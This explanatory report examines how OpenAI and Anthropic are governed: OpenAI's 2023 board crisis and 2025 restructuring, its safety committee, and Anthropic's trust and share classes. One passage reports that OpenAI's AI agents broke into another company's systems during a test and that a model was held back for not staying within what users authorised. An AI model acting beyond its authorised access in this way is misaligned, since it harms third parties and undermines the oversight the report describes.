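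Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. As part of the split, Magnum limited directors to nine years on the board. The limit included years already served, so it forced out Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. In January 2026 former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

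### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue that a company's "mission guardians", people whom investors didn't choose but who can override them, may do too much to protect its mission. They also accept the more common worry that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all press them to put profit first. A company can pay managers more when profits rise, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting society, and investors can't remove guardians who make mistakes. Guardians may therefore harm investors and damage their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

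Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined guardians of this kind with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales, and the licensee ended up with permanent rights. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to reinstate him within days. Anthropic has had no such crisis, and Fried and Reiter suggest this may be because a large enough majority of its shareholders can end its trust. They predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors can't remove.

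Three companies, two of which failed, are too few to estimate the risk, particularly since Anthropic is young and may not yet have faced a hard enough choice. People also disagree about how far safety concerns explain Altman's dismissal. The case for double trouble therefore depends heavily on Ben & Jerry's, and Fried and Reiter's reading of it has several problems.

The claim that Ben & Jerry's independent directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted depends on what the outcome is compared with. Without them, Unilever would presumably have renewed the licence of Avi Zinger, who sold the ice cream in Israel, and he would have gone on selling in the settlements. On that issue the mission ended up roughly where it would have been anyway, except that the directors lost the chance to refuse a later renewal. They lost more after Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, whose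 changes pushed them off the board. The dispute over Israel may not have been the only reason for the spin-off, though.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision about Israel fell outside the company's historical mission, which its articles described as "nonpartisan". If so, the directors were pursuing a cause of their own, which is a danger when nobody can remove them, rather than following their mission so zealously that it backfired.

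The harm to Unilever is hard to measure too. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results then. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after an activist investor joined the board and a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug maker GSK angered shareholders. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers. That is a reason to look for a second opinion, though it doesn't make his account wrong.

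Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, views the same history more favourably. She found the independent board's composition "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the mission, and much more effective than contractual promises, but she wrote before Magnum's new rules emptied the board. The structure worked for two decades, but its protection was weak if a new owner could lawfully remove the directors by rewriting the bylaws. The former directors dispute that this was lawful.

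The case better supports the narrower conclusion that a division of power between directors and an owner can last for years if both sides avoid a serious fight. The directors could veto uses of the brand, but they didn't control the chief executive or the money, and they seem to have overestimated what their veto could achieve. Unilever couldn't correct them quickly, but they needed its cooperation to carry out their decision.

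### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments under market pressure. The law professor Roberto Tallarita first applied it to AI companies in 2023.

Hart and Zingales imagine a clean company whose shares trade at $100 and a bidder who offers $110, planning to save money by dumping waste. A shareholder might give up the extra $10 to prevent the pollution if her choice decided the outcome. But she owns one share in a million, so she assumes that the bid will succeed or fail whatever she does, feels little responsibility and sells. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins even though they would have preferred a clean company. Directors who expect such a bid may start dumping waste themselves to raise the share price and keep bidders away. Many directors also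 believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

Hart and Zingales's remedies, which include shares with extra votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, take power from ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this won't be enough for AI companies, because the main threat comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits. A frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers or the partner that supplies its computing power, so they can press for growth by threatening to leave, even if the charter gives them no votes. This is another case of resource dependence, made stronger because those the company depends on also own part of it.

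The argument explains why a board with full legal authority might still give way, but its main evidence is the reversal at OpenAI. Employees there may have backed Altman out of loyalty or belief in his plans, as well as to protect the value of their shares. One episode is not enough to support the chapter's prediction that such governance tools will continue to fail at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fried and Reiter cite the same episode as an example of guardians doing too much, and the two accounts are compatible. A board can have the right to dismiss a chief executive, use it badly and lose because the staff won't accept the decision. Giving the board more legal power wouldn't have made the staff easier to replace.

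McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest giving outsiders who care about safety seats on the board, for example by letting a government or AI safety organisations appoint one or a few directors. Such directors could learn what the company was doing and object early, which members of the public can't do through a lawsuit. But a less careful competitor might still build whatever the company refused to, so McDonnell and Rozenshtein also propose lighter regulation or preference in government contracts for companies with stronger governance. They admit that nobody yet knows whether the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic discourage dangerous risks, and they worry most that regulators will trust such structures and do too little themselves.

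## Has OpenAI's nonprofit been able to control the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit has had the legal right to control the company since creating it in 2019. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used that right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed to take him back four days later because the staff and Microsoft wouldn't accept the decision. In 2025 an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware narrowed the nonprofit's control but spelled out its power over safety. There is no public evidence that the nonprofit has used this power to stop anything.

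### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) described its goal as AI that benefits humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders hoped that a laboratory with no investors to repay could more easily put human benefit first, although it relied on donations.

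By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. They expected to spend billions of dollars, but a nonprofit has no shares to offer investors or recruits. To solve this problem, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap had any effect. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which its leaders thought possible if they built artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

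The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it at any one time, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) quotes a later warning that investors would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

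These rules kept financial interests out of the board's most sensitive votes, but they didn't apply to staff, who received what OpenAI called "startup-like equity". The board could overrule investors, and most of its members had no money at stake, but it relied on researchers and engineers who could have a lot at stake.

*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and had raised this to more than $13 billion by 2024. Microsoft also ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models, so the partnership solved OpenAI's shortages of money and computing power. Microsoft had very little formal say in OpenAI, since it got no seat on the nonprofit's board and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. But OpenAI now relied on one company for both, which is a clear case of resource dependence.

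### Five days in November 2023

At the start of the crisis the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Brockman its president and Sutskever its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff, and investors had no vote in choosing directors.

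On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job, but they gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours (Fortune, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) soon reported that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

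On Saturday investors began pressing the board to bring Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of wrongdoing or OpenAI's safety practices. The directors still gave no examples of what Altman had done.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

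By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured staff that it had jobs for everyone. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of 770 employees signed, or about 91%, while Collins-Burke gives 95%. The accounts may differ because the number of signatures grew during the day. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board.

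Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Brockman also returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

No court overruled the board, and no investor had the votes to. But the staff could leave for Microsoft, which offered them jobs and had plenty of computing power and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology.

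By Monday the directors had to choose between reinstating Altman and controlling a company with almost no staff, while most of its former employees did the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them. Even a director who cared only about safety might have reinstated him.

The staff also had money at stake that week. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. For example, if an engineer expected to sell $2 million of shares and stayed under a new chief executive, the buyers might withdraw. Signing the letter carried very little risk for her, because she would probably get her $2 million if the board gave way and had the offer of a job at Microsoft if it held firm.

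This doesn't prove that the staff acted for money. Some may have been loyal to Altman, some were probably angry that nobody would explain the decision, and few people want to be among the last 40 not to sign. All of these motives favoured signing, so even a nearly unanimous letter can't show which mattered most. But they left the directors with hardly any allies. An employee who suspected that the board was right had only one vague sentence of explanation to go on, and had to risk her savings and oppose her colleagues.

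OpenAI's 2019 rules were meant to protect against pressure to put profit first from investors and from directors with a financial stake. They did not cover employees with shares, who were the source of much of that pressure during the crisis.

### Safety, trust or poor preparation?

People still disagree about why the board fired Altman. Fried and Reiter write that safety was apparently part of the reason. Many observers assumed the directors thought Altman was moving too fast, because Sutskever was among OpenAI's more safety-minded researchers and Toner and McCauley had ties to the AI safety community.

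The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023, reached a different conclusion after reading more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the decision to remove Altman came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

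OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report. The directors who commissioned it got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them a reason to want the dispute to end quietly. But the findings partly supported the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, as OODAloop (2024) reported.

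Later testimony supports the account of broken trust. It came from a lawsuit in which Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Murati. At the 2026 trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but it was deciding his own claims, not whether the board had been right about Altman.

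The board's distrust of Altman is hard to separate from concerns about safety. In 2024 Toner said publicly that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, though she and the other former directors have reason to defend their decision to dismiss him. A part-time board gets most of its information about safety from the chief executive, so directors who can't believe him can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. WilmerHale may well be right that no safety dispute triggered the dismissal, but the directors may still have acted partly so that they could oversee safety.

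The board's poor preparation better explains why it lost than why it fired Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors rushed, gave key stakeholders no notice, and didn't conduct a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They didn't expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

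With better preparation, the directors could have published a few checkable examples and made sure Murati and other senior managers would publicly support them. It is unclear whether they would have won, because more notice would also have given Altman more time to organise his supporters, and the engineer with $2 million of shares would still have had a reason to sign.

### What the 2025 agreement changed

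The new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the nonprofit's board, with the power to delay releases, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. Altman left the committee that year.

Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide as much money as it was seeking. Its proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control by having a public benefit corporation run the business on its own, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in health care, education and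 science.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already reviewing OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI staff, urged both offices to intervene. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was fully meeting its legal obligations.

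OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The table below draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Control of management | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and can veto safety decisions |
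| Which comes first | Mission | Directors balance mission and profit | Mission on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2% by press reports, plus all profit above the caps | About 9–19% by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |
| Limits on investors' profit | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's *Our structure* values the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the deal closed, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. However small its stake, the Foundation has special shares that let it appoint all of the company's directors and remove any of them. Ebrahim confuses ownership with control in arguing that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

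Shareholders' one way to push back is to remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, it would need the support of about nine-tenths of all the other shares to pass, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets the terms on safety, and Delaware obtained similar commitments. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter,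 can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.

The attorney general can take disputes under the agreement to a California court. The Foundation doesn't need the attorney general's permission to consent to a change in the company's control or mission, but it must give 21 days' notice first, which is long enough for the attorney general to prepare a lawsuit.

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, though weaker than the 2019 structure. Much depends on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model clearly does. But Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the restructuring, OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That looks like an ordinary business decision, which directors may make with profit in mind, yet it puts pressure on every later release decision because it commits the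 company to earning or raising enormous sums.

The agreement also does nothing about the weakness that undid the board in 2023. Employees still own a large part of the company, and their possible gains are no longer capped. The Foundation now has far more to lose too. If a safety decision halved the share price, its stake would fall by about $65 billion. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation's right to extra shares could also bias it towards speed. OpenAI says the stake aligns the Foundation's incentives with the company's growth. Growth would fund more grants, but the same incentive could make the Foundation reluctant to tell the company to stop if it had to.

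Fried and Reiter think the restructuring did little to reduce the opposite danger, that the guardians will do too much. Fried told Gioino that the current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but that their successors might be less congenial. The choice of directors therefore matters a great deal.

### The first year

In autumn 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. One advantage is that the Foundation's directors can see what the company is doing, whereas the 2023 board complained that it couldn't get reliable information. But these nine people supervise themselves. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, who thinks the agreement is much stronger than earlier proposals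 but says of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Under the agreement, OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director, in addition to Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone had to step down from the company's board. OpenAI appointed a new director instead, so the number of people on both boards didn't fall.

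Critics who published an OpenAI Report Card a year after the agreement accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but suspect it was a publicity move because it came soon after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Christiano was a strange choice if OpenAI only wanted reassuring publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining. He brings the expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for, but he has only one of 11 votes at the Foundation and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

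The most widely repeated complaint about the restructuring is that OpenAI deleted the word "safely" from its mission. Ebrahim noticed the change in OpenAI's tax form for 2024. The mission in earlier forms was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but in the new form it was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim thinks this will make it harder to hold the boards accountable for safety.

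The change is probably less important than it looks. In 2019 OpenAI had already used almost the same short wording as the new form, and the board used it again when it dismissed Altman. The agreement with California leaves the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate unchanged and adds specific duties on safety. Fried also thinks losing the word won't matter much, since the Foundation keeps its veto on safety. Deleting the phrase about financial return is arguably more revealing, because the phrase described something that had stopped being true.

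The newsletter Platformer reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to promote the mission inside and outside the company. OpenAI described the closure as a routine reorganisation. The report card counts the team among four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years. Other people may have taken over the team's work, but four closures are harder to dismiss as routine than one.

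The report card makes a stronger case about conflicts of interest. It cites evidence from the Musk trial about a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. A conflict of interest doesn't show that the contract was bad for OpenAI, and directors can handle a conflict properly by recusing themselves from the decision. But OpenAI counts D'Angelo as an independent director, and the agreement lets the company's board decide which of its members are independent.

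The critics also overstate parts of their case. They write that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and fund the Safety and Security Committee properly, but California's memorandum contains no such clause. It does let the Foundation demand staff and other help from the company, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them. The Foundation could therefore fix a staff shortage on the committee, and not doing so would be its own choice.

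### Has the safety committee blocked anything?

In a November 2025 Associated Press interview, carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Zico Kolter confirmed that his safety committee at OpenAI could ask the company to delay a model until certain conditions were met. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential, and no such case is publicly known.

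Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee can intervene after that decision. A TechCrunch report, relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The same report notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's security incidents.

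Later that month OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to worries among OpenAI's researchers. Neither article mentions the committee.

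Managers may have held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse it. A veto can work this way without anyone using it. But the managers may equally have worried about customers, regulators or another embarrassing incident, and would have made the same decision without a committee. The committee could help outsiders tell which explanation is right without revealing secrets, for instance by publishing how many models it reviewed each year and how often it asked for changes. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of each major decision.

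Altman also postponed OpenAI's public listing, for which the company had filed confidentially in June 2026. In September he said that the listing wouldn't happen that year and that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

This delay and the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra both count in OpenAI's favour, since a company that has drifted from its mission rarely gives up money for it. But the delay was also convenient, because a listing would have required OpenAI to explain the recent incidents to new investors in detail. As far as the public record shows, managers made both decisions, so the decisions are evidence about Altman and his staff more than about the nonprofit's control over them.

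Staying private does not free OpenAI from its need for money either. It lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, and without a listing it has to keep raising money from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and other private investors. Such investors set the terms in 2024 that pushed OpenAI to restructure. Fried expects that if the Foundation's powers make a listing difficult, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. California's part of the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, so the state could refuse.

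## Will Anthropic's trust hold against shareholders and founders?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outsiders that elects part of its board, is in a strong position against ordinary shareholders but a much weaker one against the founders. When Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the trust could fill three of the seven board seats by itself, and a fourth only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The trust has elected directors, but there is no public evidence that it has ever removed one or stopped the company from doing anything.

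### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research and, according to TIME, wrote most of the charter that commits OpenAI to developing powerful AI safely. He left around the end of 2020 with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, over disagreements about AI safety (Observer, *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom*, 2025). The seven founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation.

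That legal form didn't settle who should sit on the board. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that it gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". He also said the founders expected a conflict between being first to sell the best model, which earns a company more, and testing a model for longer, which can make its researchers more confident that it is safe. The founders wanted directors who would allow the extra time when it mattered.

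When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. Amodei said the episode made him feel that Anthropic's checks and balances were the right approach.

### What the trust was designed to do

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that ordinary company law pushes directors to favour shareholders, which it thought unsuitable for a company whose mistakes could badly hurt people with no connection to it. Its remedy was a trust with five trustees who had no financial interest in Anthropic. They would hold a special class of stock, Class T, and use it to elect directors accountable to them.

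At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes in its design. TIME reported in 2024 that the company had already raised enough for the trust to gain its third seat that November.

Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers had reasons to test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to market. The trustees receive advance notice of some major actions, but this doesn't give them a veto. They can also ask the company for information. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect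 customers' confidential information.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano left the trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

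Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before electing their successors. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to keep evaluating one another. Short terms could also discourage dissent, because a trustee who starts a dispute with the company will need the other trustees' support within a year to stay on.

Shah was still chair in autumn 2026. His colleagues included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. None of these four is best known for research on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says the trust looks like a good governance body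 but not an AI safety body. A former central banker may be very good at noticing evasive answers from managers, but he would need help judging their technical claims about a model.

### Five classes of share

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was planning to give its founders extra voting power to protect them from outside shareholders. The company published its prospectus on 26 October. According to NDTV Profit and thezvi, it now has five classes of share.

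| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders control | One share with 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board, with a condition on one seat | No |
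| E | Employees other than the founders | Special matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1% doesn't shrink if Anthropic issues more shares. But Dario Amodei can't use it alone, because each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC votes, and most decisions need a majority. He and his sister would need two more founders to agree. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of it.

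A founder can lose a place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for serious misconduct or a similar cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 straight days, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, and ordinary shareholders then elect the directors that the trust doesn't elect. A Reuters story on KSL adds that from then on directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover.

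The trust would keep its share after the founders' share was gone, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on. But he thinks this will happen only well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If he's right, the trust will be strongest only after the most dangerous decisions have been made.

### Who fills the seventh seat?

The founders have enough votes to decide three of the seven board seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those three, and Daniela chairs the board.

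Accounts of the other four seats seem to conflict. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report on a September draft of the prospectus, wrote that the trust would elect all four. Stokel-Walker also writes that the trust can appoint and remove four directors. But according to Boston 25 News, which reported on the public filing, the trust elects only three directors alone. It nominates the seventh, who can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee.

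The more detailed account is almost certainly right. Fried, the law professor who writes about mission guardians, also told The Irish Times (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026) that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four choices. The simpler reports aren't exactly wrong, since all four directors belong to the trust's class, but they leave out the condition that matters most in a dispute.

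The trust is weaker than in the original plan. In 2023 Anthropic promised it the power to elect three of five directors, or 60% of the board. It can now elect three of seven on its own, or 43%. Fried called the trust's authority "watered down", although he doesn't think the changes fundamentally alter Anthropic's governance.

Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to choose a listed company's board candidates, but they exempt a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over the board. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which gave a founder a say over the seat that provides the trust's formal majority.

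### Can anyone still end the trust?

In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats. Fried and Reiter, writing before Anthropic published its prospectus, call this provision a kill switch and point out that shareholders could also use it to remove the directors the trust had elected.

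The trust can still be overruled in some way, but the people who would have to agree have changed. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and the employees' votes on special matters presumably exist partly for this purpose. If the founders' share has its usual weight in such a vote, everyone else has 49.9%, so outside investors couldn't reach even a simple majority without the founders. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, the founders would need only a third of the remaining votes.

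Investors could still help end the trust, but probably could not end it against the founders' wishes. The trust is therefore well protected if a pension fund or a rival company buys a large stake, but much less so if the founders and their staff turn against the trustees.

### A vote on the chief executive

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Its safety researchers want three more months of testing, but the chief executive wants to release it next week. The three directors elected by the trust alone want to dismiss him. The three elected by the founders' votes, including the chief executive, want to keep him. With all seven directors present, a dismissal needs four votes.

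| Who controls the seventh seat | If that director votes to dismiss | If that director backs the chief executive | Can the trust replace that director and try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4–3, he goes | 3–4, he stays | Yes |
| The trust, with the committee's consent | 4–3, he goes | 3–4, he stays | Only if the committee agrees |

Under the rules in the prospectus, neither side can be sure of four votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, so the committee can't install its own candidate, but the trust can't replace that director without the committee. If the trust alone controlled the seat, its side could eventually win, provided it acted before the release.

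But the founders' side can win without four votes. If the seat were empty, the vote would be 3–3, the motion would fail, and the chief executive could go ahead with the release. The committee might be able to keep the seat empty by refusing to consent to the trust's nominees.

A real vote might go differently, since directors owe their duties to the company and needn't agree with whoever elected them. Conflicts of interest could also change the count. If Dario Amodei and his sister both left the meeting, which they might not agree to do, five directors would remain. Three votes would then be enough under Delaware's default rule, so the trust's three directors could dismiss him without the seventh director's vote.

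Most releases will never come to a vote like this. In practice, managers under the chief executive decide unless the directors step in. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself or give directors orders, so it would have to replace directors, and the new ones might not act in time.

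The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They could warn the other directors, but Anthropic has no agreement with a state attorney general like the one that lets OpenAI's safety committee halt a release.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each and another $26 billion privately, for a total of over $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. The private investors included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which sell computing power or chips that Anthropic needs. They have little or no formal say in its affairs, but they still have power over it as suppliers.

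The Korea Times puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion. Other totals are lower, probably because they count fewer kinds of contract. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, for example, counts roughly $637 billion in deals with named suppliers. If Anthropic paid the larger sum evenly over ten years, it would owe about $22 billion a quarter, more than its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The real payments won't be so even, but Anthropic has to grow a great deal to afford them, and it must pay for some of the capacity whether it uses it or not.

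A short delay to one model wouldn't ruin the company, which had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing brought in more. A long pause, or a series of delays that let competitors take its customers, would be harder to withstand. A board that stopped releases for a year would be choosing to pay for data centres that earned far less than planned.

The founders also have more to lose. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, although they have pledged to give most of it away. If a safety decision halved the share price, their holdings would fall by about $75 billion on paper. The trustees would lose nothing, and the trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, has no stake to protect.

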